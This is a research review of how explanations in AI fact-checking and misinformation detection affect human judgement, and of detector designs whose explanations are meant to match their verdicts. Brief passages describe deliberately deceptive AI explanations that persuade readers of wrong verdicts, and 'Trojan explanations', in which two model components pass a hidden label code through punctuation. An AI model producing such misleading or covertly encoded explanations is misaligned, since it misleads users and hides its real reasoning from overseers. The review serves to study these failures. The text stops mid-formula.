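A display's design can affect agreement even when the underlying numbers are the same. Lim (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, showed 180 people 12 political headlines with verdicts from an imaginary fact-checker. Three displays imitated LIME, SHAP and attention highlights, using the same invented word scores. Two others showed social media comments or excerpts from news articles, and a control group saw only the verdict.

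Participants rated each headline from "false" to "true", and each answer received a score from 1 to 4, where 4 meant it fully matched the truth. The average was 3.49 with the SHAP display, 3.21 with the attention display and 3.24 with no explanation. The SHAP display showed whether each word supported "real" or "fake", while the attention display used a single colour. Lim suggests that showing which label each word supported made the explanation more convincing.

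The scores also varied less among people who saw the LIME or SHAP displays than in the control group. Lim considers this a benefit because the explanations led to more uniform judgements, but uniformity helps only if the verdicts are right. Lim compared people's answers with the truth of each headline and describes no headlines with wrong verdicts. The experiment therefore measured how well a display supports a correct verdict, and the same display might make a wrong verdict just as convincing.

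Lim also cites *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), an experiment on detecting deceptive writing in which extra details, even irrelevant ones, could make people follow a machine's predictions more often.

### Before and after the verdict

Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, recorded people's first judgements and separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Seventy people each judged 25 short news items as true or fake, then judged them again after seeing one of five displays:

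- no verdict;
- the verdict and the detector's score for it;
- the verdict and score with all the SHAP highlights at once;
- the verdict and score with up to 24 highlights, which participants revealed three at a time;
- the same gradual display with a warning that the detector might fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events.

Everyone saw five items with each display. Yao chose the 25 items so that the detector was wrong on 10 of them, and the overall accuracy figures therefore do not represent ordinary use.

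The table covers only the wrong verdicts, with 140 answers for each display. The last column comes from the thesis, and the others are partly reconstructed from its published figures. Those figures don't quite add up for the first row, so its counts may be off by one.

| Display | Agreed with the wrong verdict at first | Changed to agree | Changed to disagree | Agreed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
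| Verdict only | 41 | 45 | 1 | 85 (60.7%) |
| All highlights at once | 40 | 46 | 0 | 86 (61.4%) |
| Gradual highlights | 53 | 31 | 2 | 82 (58.6%) |
| Gradual highlights and warning | 40 | 38 | 5 | 73 (52.1%) |

Showing all the highlights at once made practically no difference. With or without them, people ended up agreeing with about 61% of the wrong verdicts and changed about 45% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones. Nearly half of the final agreement with wrong verdicts came from people who had made the same mistake before they saw the verdict.

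Highlights might not help because they don't add facts about the subject. One true item in the study was about the venom of the blue-ringed octopus, which can kill 26 adults. The detector labelled the item fake, and across all the displays, the share of people who judged it correctly fell from 67.1% to 44.3%. Readers could not learn how poisonous the animal is from a highlight on "venom" or "kill".

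Showing the highlights gradually may have helped people resist wrong verdicts better than showing them all at once. Final agreement with wrong verdicts was only slightly lower with gradual highlights, but more people in that condition had happened to agree with those verdicts from the start. Among answers that were right at first, 31 of 87 (36%) changed to match the wrong verdict with gradual highlights, compared with 46 of 100 (46%) when all the highlights appeared together. Gradual highlights did not make people less willing to accept correct verdicts. When the detector was right and they had been wrong, people changed their answer in 27 of 38 cases (71%) with gradual highlights and 27 of 46 (59%) with all the highlights at once.

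The evidence that gradual highlights help people resist wrong verdicts is weak. Yao compared gradual highlights with showing all the highlights at once, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and items. The odds ratio for adopting a wrong verdict that people had initially disagreed with was 0.71, where a value below 1 favours gradual highlights. But the 95% interval ran from 0.40 to 1.27, so gradual highlights could also have made people more likely to adopt wrong verdicts. People also spent longer on the gradual display, with a median of 7.8 seconds compared with 4.0 for the other. The extra time or the clicking may have mattered more than the order of the words. Yao points out that a static display with an enforced delay would be a fairer comparison.

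Final agreement with wrong verdicts was 52.1% with the warning and 58.6% with gradual highlights alone, but the first judgements suggest that the warning did not cause the difference. Fewer people in the warning group had agreed with the wrong verdicts at first, and slightly more changed their answer to match one. The warning may also have discouraged people from accepting useful corrections. When the detector was right and they had been wrong, they followed it in 27 of 53 cases with the warning, compared with 27 of 38 without it. Yao describes this as a possible trade-off, but the statistical results are also consistent with the warning having no effect.

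People also became more confident without becoming more accurate. Across all five displays, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 71.8% between the first and second judgements, while confidence rose by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Confidence rose most with gradual highlights, by about 10 points.

Yao recruited participants through personal networks, student communities and online forums, and most were young adults with a university education. Each person saw only about two wrong verdicts per display. The items the detector got wrong may also have been harder than the others. Nobody checked whether participants noticed or understood the colours. These limits matter most for the small differences between displays.

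The detector was a publicly available version of RoBERTa, trained on Kaggle's "Fake and Real News", which Verma audited under the name ISOT. It probably learned some of the same shortcuts, such as newswire style. Among its mistakes, it labelled as fake an Investopedia article explaining stagflation. But neither Verma nor Yao audited this version, and Yao did not test whether the SHAP highlights were faithful. Participants may therefore have seen accurate highlights of a shortcut, inaccurate highlights, or some of each.

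Other studies of highlights have had similar results. Yao cites a 2024 experiment by Chaleshtori and colleagues on verifying legal claims, in which adding highlights to the verdict and its confidence did not consistently improve decisions. Warren and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking studies in which word attributions did little to help people judge claims but could lead them to follow a system that was clearly wrong.

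### What people expect AI to be good at

People's beliefs about AI may affect how they interpret a highlight. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026), from Penn State University, describes a study in which 291 people in the United States saw six headlines in simulated social media posts. Some posts carried a label from an AI fact-checker and others from a human one. The explanation referred to contradicting evidence, pointed out suspicious wording, or was missing.

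Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. They considered AI better at spotting linguistic red flags and people better at combining evidence from several sources. They also preferred some explanation to none.

A highlight on suspicious wording fits the first of these beliefs. Someone who sees "shocking" highlighted may think the detector is doing what AI does well, and so have less reason to question the verdict. But suspicious wording can easily be a shortcut, like the leftover web captions in ISOT.

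The Penn State results are about trust, so they do not show that believing AI is good at judging wording makes people miss its errors. Mengqi Liao, the study's first author, hopes explanations will help users calibrate their trust by letting them judge how a system reached its decision. To do that with highlighted wording, users would have to question AI's ability to judge wording, a skill they believe it has.

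An experiment could test this by showing people two detectors that give the same wrong verdicts but have different faithful highlights. One detector might rely on a sensible-looking word such as "hoax", and the other on an obviously irrelevant one such as "Getty". If people rejected the second detector's mistakes more often but still accepted its correct verdicts, the highlights would have helped them notice errors. If they rejected both its mistakes and its correct verdicts more often, the highlights would only have made them distrust the detector.

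## Do written explanations help people judge claims when the system is wrong?

Yao's participants could not learn how poisonous a blue-ringed octopus is from a highlight on the word "venom". A written explanation could include that fact, a source and an argument. But if the verdict is wrong, the explanation will usually contain a false fact or a faulty argument, and a reader who knows little about octopuses may not notice.

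### Accuracy with right and wrong explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia, trying to make them hard to judge. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, the 2023 language model behind ChatGPT, which received ten Wikipedia passages with each claim. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

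People who saw only the claims were correct 59% of the time. Accuracy was 73% with the Wikipedia passages and 74% with GPT-3.5's explanation, which included its verdict. With the explanation, people also needed about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The results look much less favourable when the claims are split by whether GPT-3.5 was right.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Their accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
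|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

People who read GPT-3.5's wrong explanations accepted about two-thirds of its wrong verdicts. The claims it got wrong were harder for everyone, but people who saw no explanation still judged them more accurately. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones did not make them suspicious.

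Whether explanations or passages are better on average depends on how often the system is right. If p is the share of right verdicts, the table gives:

accuracy with explanations = 0.87 × p + 0.35 × (1 − p)

accuracy with passages = 0.79 × p + 0.54 × (1 − p)

If people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would judge claims equally well with explanations and with passages when the system was right about 70% of the time. With a system that was right 95% of the time, they would be correct on 84% of claims with explanations and 78% with passages, but those reading explanations would still accept about two-thirds of the wrong verdicts. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, but the experiment can't show whether people would notice them more easily.

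Only 16 people saw each display, and they gave roughly 70 answers on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong. The experiment also had no group that saw a verdict without reasons, so people might have followed a "false" verdict just as readily without them.

### What the reasons add to a wrong verdict

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI feedback with and without explanations. In the study, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they received feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. 289 participants received only a label, and the other 300 received a label with an explanation. About half of the feedback was wrong.

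Danry and colleagues produced wrong explanations by having GPT-3, an older model, complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" for false headlines and "This is FALSE because" for true ones. They selected the clearest results. One false headline announced that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, was planning an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The wrong explanation described a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology". The researchers call such explanations deceptive, but a system could also produce the same text by mistake.

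*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, reports that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and that adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, the corresponding figures are −1.72 and −0.72. Because the statistical model includes interactions between its variables, it is unclear whether the figures for true headlines are the full effects or have to be added to those for false headlines. In either case, the explanation made a wrong label more persuasive.

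Danry and colleagues also found that people changed their ratings more after wrong explanations than after right ones. They suggest this may be because false stories are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that most people's first ratings leaned the right way, which left wrong explanations more room to change them. On a five-point scale, someone who first rates a false headline 2 can move only one point down after a right explanation, but three points up after a wrong one. This problem does not affect the comparison between wrong labels with and without reasons.

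A written explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

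*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which people could not check a language model's answers for themselves. Both the model's reasoning and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct. Many readers of a news claim can't check it either, at least until they look for evidence elsewhere.

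Professional experience may change the effect. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, tested 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists with a simulated detector. Its explanations came from people, to imitate what a better system might offer. Written explanations improved the crowd workers' performance but not the journalists'. The explanatory features also led some crowd workers to trust wrong predictions blindly. With so few journalists, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on them.

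### Which errors people notice

When people in Si and colleagues' explanation group resisted a wrong verdict, their most common reason (40.7% of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 called false a true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader could spot this mistake without knowing anything about Hughes. A newer model would probably contradict itself less often, so its remaining mistakes could be harder to catch.

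Poor logic can also reduce an explanation's influence. Danry and colleagues counted an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. The bus tour explanation seems to fail this test, since an organisation could run a bus tour without planning "Abort-a-Palooza". Logically invalid explanations lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points. The effect on true headlines was similar in size but not statistically significant. Checking the logic would not expose an invented statement that the organisation had announced the event on its website, because that statement would fully support the label if it were true.

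In a study by Danry and colleagues, participants who did well on a test of general thinking skills, which measured how well they resist an intuitive but wrong first answer, were not measurably better at resisting wrong explanations. People who said they knew a lot about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a wrong explanation. The researchers suspect overconfidence, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a persuasive explanation may have made them feel better informed.

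An error in the reasoning can make people reject a right answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to six factual questions, with the reasoning written out in steps. In half of the cases, the reasoning contained a deliberate error. For example, the answer to whether Miami is on the American West Coast was correctly "no", but the flawed reasoning first placed Miami in California.

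People accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning, a difference of about 16 answers out of 204. The answers seem to have been right in both conditions, since the researchers took them from the dataset and varied only the reasoning. If so, people who rejected answers because of the flaws made their judgments less accurate. Their caution was still sensible, because a system that says Miami is in California deserves less trust on the next question. The experiment shows that some people notice bad reasoning, but it doesn't show how often they would reject a wrong answer because of it.

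The explanation format that looks clearest is not necessarily the best for finding mistakes. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. People preferred formats that laid out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they detected and located errors better in simple step-by-step reasoning. Similarly, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help and found that the features of explanations people trusted differed from those that predicted a correct answer.

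### Explaining how the warnings work

An explanation can describe the labelling system instead of giving reasons about a particular claim. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) showed 20 social media posts, half with false headlines, to 1,473 Americans and asked how likely they would be to share each one. One group saw no warnings. Another saw warnings on the false headlines, and a third saw the same warnings with a description of how ordinary people's ratings and machine learning had produced them.

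The researchers measured sharing discernment, the difference between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. Warnings without a description increased this difference by about half. Adding a description seemed to increase it further, but the evidence for this was weaker. The description did not make people report more trust in the warnings.

Epstein and colleagues made their imaginary system always right so they could study people's reactions to warnings separately from the accuracy of any real system. The study therefore had no wrong warnings for people to resist. Every warning came with the same description, so the description could not have helped people identify an individual mistake. If it makes people take warnings more seriously in general, it might do the same for wrong ones.

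### When explanations agree or conflict

Some detectors could explain both an article's content, such as sensational wording, and its social context, such as the accounts that shared it. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested each kind of explanation alone and both together, either agreeing or conflicting. Explanations generally helped people detect misinformation, but how much they helped depended significantly on whether the two kinds agreed. The order in which people saw them could also affect accuracy, and this effect differed between COVID-19 and political items.

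As with attribution methods, two explanations can agree because they share a mistake, but a reader may still treat the agreement as confirmation. Conflicting explanations could make readers examine a wrong verdict more closely, or make them doubt a correct one.

*AI, Take the Wheel* shows how strongly agreement can influence people. Teams abandoned a correct answer for wrong AI advice only 1.7% of the time, but this rose to more than 10% when AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, but this rose to 64.5% when one AI system had confirmed their own wrong answer. The teams did much better overall than Si and colleagues' participants, perhaps partly because they were answering questions as a group rather than checking news individually.

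### Arguments for both verdicts

Si and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance by having GPT-3.5 write one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. On claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, showing people both arguments raised their accuracy from 35% to 56%. On claims where it was right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%.

Contrasting explanations are therefore better on average only if the system is right less than 60% of the time. They lower people's accuracy by 14 percentage points when the system is right and raise it by 21 when it is wrong. If p is the share of verdicts that are right, the two displays break even when 0.14 × p = 0.21 × (1 − p), or p = 0.60. A system with accuracy below that would be of little use for true-or-false claims anyway. The calculation counts every mistake equally, though, and an operator might accept more small errors to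 avoid a few serious ones.

Part of the harm arises because a model can write a convincing argument for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre's 2,326 wins ranked him third among baseball managers. GPT-3.5's supporting argument repeated that he was third, while its opposing argument correctly placed him fifth. A reader who didn't know the ranking had no good way to choose between them. In other cases, both arguments reached the same verdict even though the model was told to argue opposite sides, and people adopted that verdict.

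The contrasting display also gave no overall verdict, so people had no wrong verdict to follow, which may explain some of the improvement. The display was not significantly better than the Wikipedia passages alone, whether GPT-3.5 was right or wrong.

When people saw the passages alongside an ordinary explanation, their accuracy stayed at 87% when the system's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy rose from 35% to 43%, but the increase was not statistically significant. They also took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation no longer saved them time.

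Warren and colleagues tested a different way of showing disagreement. Their fact-checking system gave a verdict and a certainty figure, and all participants could open the two evidence documents they were based on. One group saw an ordinary explanation of the verdict. A second saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty that pointed out where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted. A third saw no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

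| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Agreement and conflict in the evidence | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Certainty figure only | 72.8% | 35.5% |

Participants whose explanations pointed out conflicts used both right and wrong verdicts less, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. Some participants found these explanations confusing. One explanation, for a claim about windmills, listed two phrases from a document that lowered the system's certainty and one that raised it, leaving the reader to work out what they meant together.

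The researchers conclude that written explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence. This is plausible because 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. But every group had the documents, so the experiment did not test whether having them reduced overreliance. Explanations also seemed to replace some of the reading. People opened all the evidence 83% of the time without a written explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one.

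### Confidence figures instead of reasons

A confidence figure is the system's estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right. It is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the verdicts marked "80% confident" are correct. People can use such a figure to judge when to be careful, without reading an argument that might persuade them to accept a wrong verdict.

Cohen and colleagues compared confidence figures with written explanations on two tasks, a harder set of visual puzzles and logic questions from the American law school admission test. Twenty people saw each display, and each person received six right answers and four wrong ones from an AI system. The last column of the table shows how often people replaced a wrong answer with the correct one.

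| Task | Shown with the AI system's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions | Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
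| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, people corrected about 30 of 80 wrong answers when shown probabilities and 13 of 80 when shown explanations. The difference across all the displays narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055); chance alone would produce one this large about once in 18 experiments. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, which may have made mistakes on different puzzles, so the display was not the only thing that varied.

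The logic questions gave the opposite result. People did best with explanations from ChatGPT-5, whether the system's answer was right or wrong. They were correct 72.5% of the time overall, compared with 47.0% for people who saw probabilities, a statistically significant difference. The paper reports identical test results for overall accuracy and for correcting wrong answers, probably by mistake, so it is less certain that the improvement in correcting wrong answers was significant. Even with the best display, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

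One likely reason for the reversal is that readers can check an explanation of a logic question using only the question itself, but often need outside evidence to check an explanation of a factual claim. Explanations may therefore help less with fact-checking than they did with the logic questions, unless the reader can also consult reliable evidence.

Confidence figures can also make people less likely to accept right answers. On the puzzles, people accepted fewer right answers with probabilities than with explanations. On the logic questions, they accepted fewer than with no extra information. Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the system's answer had been used whenever its most likely option was far ahead of the next, and the person's answer had been used otherwise. Accuracy on the puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. They calculated this afterwards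 from the same participants' answers, so it needs a test with new participants.

All of this depends on the system's stated certainty tracking its accuracy. Warren and colleagues chose claims for which the system was as likely to be wrong at high certainty as at low certainty, yet people used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the people who used an overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident. The overreliance rate was 41.3% among users of that system, compared with 28.2% among users of a well-calibrated one.

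Expressing a model's confidence in words can have the same effect as expressing it as a number. Sun and colleagues ended some of the model's reasoning with a statement that it was certain and some with a statement that it was hesitant, whether or not the reasoning was sound. People accepted 96% of the answers with the confident ending, 91% with no such statement and 84% with the hesitant ending.

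A shortcut can also make a misinformation detector's confidence misleading. The invented four-word detector's probability comes from the same score as its verdict, so a reader cannot tell from the probability that the word "Reuters" determined the verdict.

### Wrong explanations and unfaithful ones

Most of these experiments varied whether the verdict or the explanation was right, but not whether the explanation was faithful. Several had no real decision to explain. Danry and colleagues chose each label before GPT-3 wrote the reasons for it, Schmitt and colleagues used explanations from people, and Epstein and colleagues described a system that did not exist. Si and colleagues used a model's own verdicts but did not test whether its explanations reflected how it had reached them. Warren and colleagues came closer, because their uncertainty explanations started from phrases that had influenced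 the model's certainty, but they did not compare these with unfaithful explanations of the same verdicts.

The results therefore can't show that people accepted wrong verdicts because the explanations were unfaithful. When GPT-3.5 misread a Wikipedia passage and repeated the misreading in its explanation, the explanation may have faithfully described how it reached the wrong verdict. The results also can't show that more faithful explanations would help people reject wrong verdicts. Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment on highlights gives some reason to doubt that they would, since faithful highlights from their most accurate classifier made people more likely to adopt its mistakes.

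Faithfulness might matter more when the detector's true reason is obviously bad, such as a reaction to the single word "cure". Few readers would accept a wrong verdict for that reason, but they would probably also reject correct verdicts given for the same reason.

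## Can a detector be built so that its explanation must match its verdict?

Most of the detectors discussed so far produce their verdict and explanation by different processes, so the two may not match. Some researchers instead build detectors that derive the verdict from the explanation.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this approach in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace the model. She also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complex ones.

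Neither argument settles the question for misinformation detectors. An explanation of one verdict can be correct without matching the model on every other input. News text also differs from the data Rudin had in mind, because a single word seldom has a fixed bearing on whether an article is true. A detector's design determines what its built-in explanation guarantees and how much that explanation reduces accuracy.

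### One part selects the words, another judges them

The two-component systems from the first section use a design called select-then-predict. A selector receives the whole article and passes on some of its words, and a predictor chooses the label from those words alone. This guarantees that the predictor never receives the other words, but they may still influence which words the selector passes on.

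Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for selected text that encodes the label in a way no user would expect, such as through punctuation or the position of the words. For example, a selector might recognise an unreliable website by its name and pass the label to the classifier through a code the two learned in training.

| Selector's hidden decision | Text it passes on | Predictor's rule | Verdict |
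|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | "minister banned diesel cars" and a comma | A comma means "fake" | Fake |
| Real | "minister banned diesel cars" and a full stop | A full stop means "real" | Real |

The user sees the same four words in both cases and assumes that the predictor considered whether the ban took place. Such a code can arise without anyone programming it, because training rewards the two parts for correct verdicts and a code is one way to reach them.

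To test whether existing systems allowed this, Jacovi and Goldberg counted the punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the selected text and trained a small classifier to guess each system's decision from the counts. On film reviews, it guessed one system's decisions correctly 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% when it used counts from the full review. On a task with four news topics, its accuracy was 41.4% with counts from the full text and between 43.3% and 47.7% with counts from the selected text, depending on the system. These increases are small, and they don't prove that any predictor used the punctuation.

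The absence of a cue can also reveal the label. A selector might send sensational words to the predictor whenever an article looks fake, and the predictor might output "real" whenever it receives none. The words highlighted in a "real" article would then be filler that doesn't explain the verdict.

Jacovi and Goldberg address this by reversing the order, in a design they call predict-select-verify. The predictor first reaches a verdict from the full article. The selector then looks for a few words that lead the same predictor to the same verdict, and the system checks that they do. The selector can no longer influence the verdict, so it can't reduce accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg also trained the predictor on random selections of words so that it could handle short fragments.

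This design guarantees only that the selected words are enough for the verdict. If either "Getty" or "featured image" is enough to make a detector answer "fake", the system can highlight only "Getty", and the user won't learn that "featured image" would also have been enough. Many selections may meet this requirement, so the system also needs a way to choose a helpful one. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking why the predictor chose one label rather than another. For example, if a claim gives the wrong opening date for a bridge, the date in the evidence explains why the label is "refuted" rather than "supported", while the bridge's name helps explain why it isn't "not enough information".

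### Verdicts from a proof

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) describes a stricter fact-checking system, which retrieves five sentences from Wikipedia as evidence. A language model works through the claim phrase by phrase, pairs each phrase with one from the evidence, and labels the pair with one of six logical relations. The software lets the model use only phrases copied from the claim and the evidence, so it can't invent a quotation.

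One of their examples is the claim "Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors annually".

| Phrase in the claim | Phrase in the evidence | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Prague Castle | Prague Castle | Equivalent |
| feeds | attracting | Unrelated |
| over 1.8 million | over 1.8 million | Equivalent |
| visitors annually | visitors annually | Equivalent |

A fixed set of rules turns the relations into a verdict. The verdict starts as "supported", and equivalent phrases leave it unchanged. The unrelated pair changes it to "not enough information", which is correct, because the evidence includes the number of visitors but nothing about their meals. If a book is a short story in the claim but a novel in the evidence, the relation is "alternation", meaning that the book can't be both, and the verdict becomes "refuted".

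Anyone can recompute ProoFVer's verdict from the relations, so the proof faithfully shows how the verdict was calculated. But the language model can choose a wrong relation. For the claim that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", it marked two negations. The second cancelled the first, so the verdict was "supported", although the evidence describes the series as a comedy drama. ProoFVer's verdict was also "supported" for the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" "is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh", although the song is his single. Removing the word "mistakenly" did not change the relations.

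The proof also doesn't explain why the language model chose a relation. The model receives the whole claim and all the evidence before it writes anything, so it could in principle pick a verdict from the claim's wording and then choose relations that lead to it. This is a reasonable concern given how Krishna and colleagues produced the training proofs. They had no proofs written by people, so they generated relations with rules and discarded any sequence that led to the wrong label. This left two possible sequences for most claims, and the correct label was a poor guide to which one was right. When they picked one arbitrarily, the trained system was right only 58.3% of the time on FEVER's development set, compared with 80.2% when they used records of how annotators had altered each claim to help them choose.

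One test suggests that ProoFVer does compare the claim with the evidence. It was right on 81.7% of the paired claims that Schuster and colleagues designed to defeat systems that ignore the evidence, while two opaque systems were right on 65.7% and 68.5%.

The proofs also helped people predict the system's verdicts. Fifteen people, mostly researchers or doctoral students, each saw some claims with a proof and others with only the retrieved evidence. They predicted 81.7% of the verdicts correctly with the proofs and 69.4% with the evidence alone. Each proof came with only the sentences it used, while the other claims came with all five retrieved sentences, so having less to read may explain part of the difference.

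A later system, *QA-NatVer* (2023), chooses each relation by asking a language model questions. This breaks the task into smaller steps, but the model's reasons for each answer remain hidden.

### Verdicts from a list of questions

Some claims require several facts. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, describe ProgramFC, in which Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, turns the claim into a short program. Another language model, FLAN-T5, answers the questions in the program, and ordinary logic combines the answers. One example is a claim that Canada is the birthplace of both James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar*. Its program has four steps:

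1. Check whether James Cameron was born in Canada. (True)
2. Ask who directed *Interstellar*. (Christopher Nolan)
3. Check whether the person named in step 2 was born in Canada. (False)
4. Label the claim true only if steps 1 and 3 are both true. (False)

These steps produce the verdict, but one of them can still be wrong. The table shows what would happen if FLAN-T5 named a different director but answered the other questions correctly.

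| Answer to step 2 | Born in Canada? | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Nolan | No | False | Yes |
| Steven Spielberg | No | False | Yes, but for a wrong reason |
| Denis Villeneuve | Yes | True | No |

All three explanations are faithful, and only the first is sound.

Pan and colleagues examined 300 of ProgramFC's wrong verdicts to see where the errors arose. When a claim needed facts from two Wikipedia articles, 71% of the errors arose because the program was correct but its execution gave a wrong answer, whereas when a claim needed facts from four, 77% arose because the program itself was faulty. They looked only at wrong verdicts, so their analysis doesn't show how many right verdicts rested on a mistake like the one about Spielberg.

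Each step is also opaque on its own. Jacovi and Goldberg mention earlier criticism that neural building blocks may not do what their names suggest. ProgramFC calls its checking function "Verify", but in one version FLAN-T5 has no access to evidence and relies on what it learned in training. The program looks the same with or without evidence. The more accurate version writes five programs and takes a majority vote, so a user who sees one program sees the reason for only one of the five votes.

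Explicit steps also have practical drawbacks. ProgramFC took four to five times as much computing time as FLAN-T5 alone. Codex also did poorly on claims whose steps are only implied, such as "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", which requires comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented.

*CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) uses newer language models and a simpler rule. It divides a claim into parts and labels the whole claim false if any part is false. If no part is false but at least one is unverifiable, it labels the whole claim unverifiable.

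The published illustration shows how the division can go wrong. It splits "Earth is a blue, flat star" into "Earth is blue", "Earth is a star" and "Earth is round", which replaces "flat" with its opposite. The verdict is still "false", because Earth isn't a star. But if the original claim had called Earth a blue, flat planet, the same error would have produced three true parts and a verdict of "true".

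Evidence can also lead a sound procedure to the wrong verdict. One claim in tests by Eldifrawi and colleagues was that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks were not effective in protecting the public from the coronavirus. The dataset labeled the claim "true", but three language models all called it false after a search found a newer source describing early advice against masks and its later reversal. The researchers treat this as newer evidence correcting an outdated label. But the claim is about what the Surgeon General had said earlier, and a later reversal would not make it false.

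CAAFC also writes its final explanation after the rule has determined the verdict. It revises the explanation until the text scores at least 4 out of 7 for identifying errors, correcting them and citing useful links. These revisions may well help readers, but only the verdicts on the separate parts are guaranteed to have determined the overall verdict.

### Training a model to give reasons that matter

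An ordinary written explanation can't serve as a calculation the way a proof can, but developers can still train a detector on explanations whose steps contribute to the verdict. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, using a method they call LonsRex. They collected about 316,000 labelled claims and had three large Qwen3 models each write a verdict and a step-by-step explanation for every claim, producing about 948,000 explanations. They discarded those with wrong verdicts or technical faults, scored the rest, and used the 200,000 highest-scoring explanations to train three small language models.

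Their test of necessity is a deletion test on the explanation. It removes one step and measures the change in the probability that a language model gives to the verdict:

contribution of a step = log(probability with every step) − log(probability without that step)

Suppose a detector assigns a probability of 0.90 to "fake" and gives a three-step explanation. Removing the first step lowers the probability to 0.60, removing the second leaves it unchanged, and removing the third raises it to 0.92. The steps' contributions are 0.41, 0 and −0.02, which average 0.13. Wang and colleagues multiply this average by the share of steps with non-negative contributions, here two-thirds, to get a necessity score of about 0.09.

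For sufficiency, they keep only the three strongest steps and measure the probability again. They write that a good explanation should contain a few steps that can support the verdict alone, but their published formula has nearly the opposite effect. It multiplies the necessity score by

1 − [log(probability with three steps) − log(probability with every step)]

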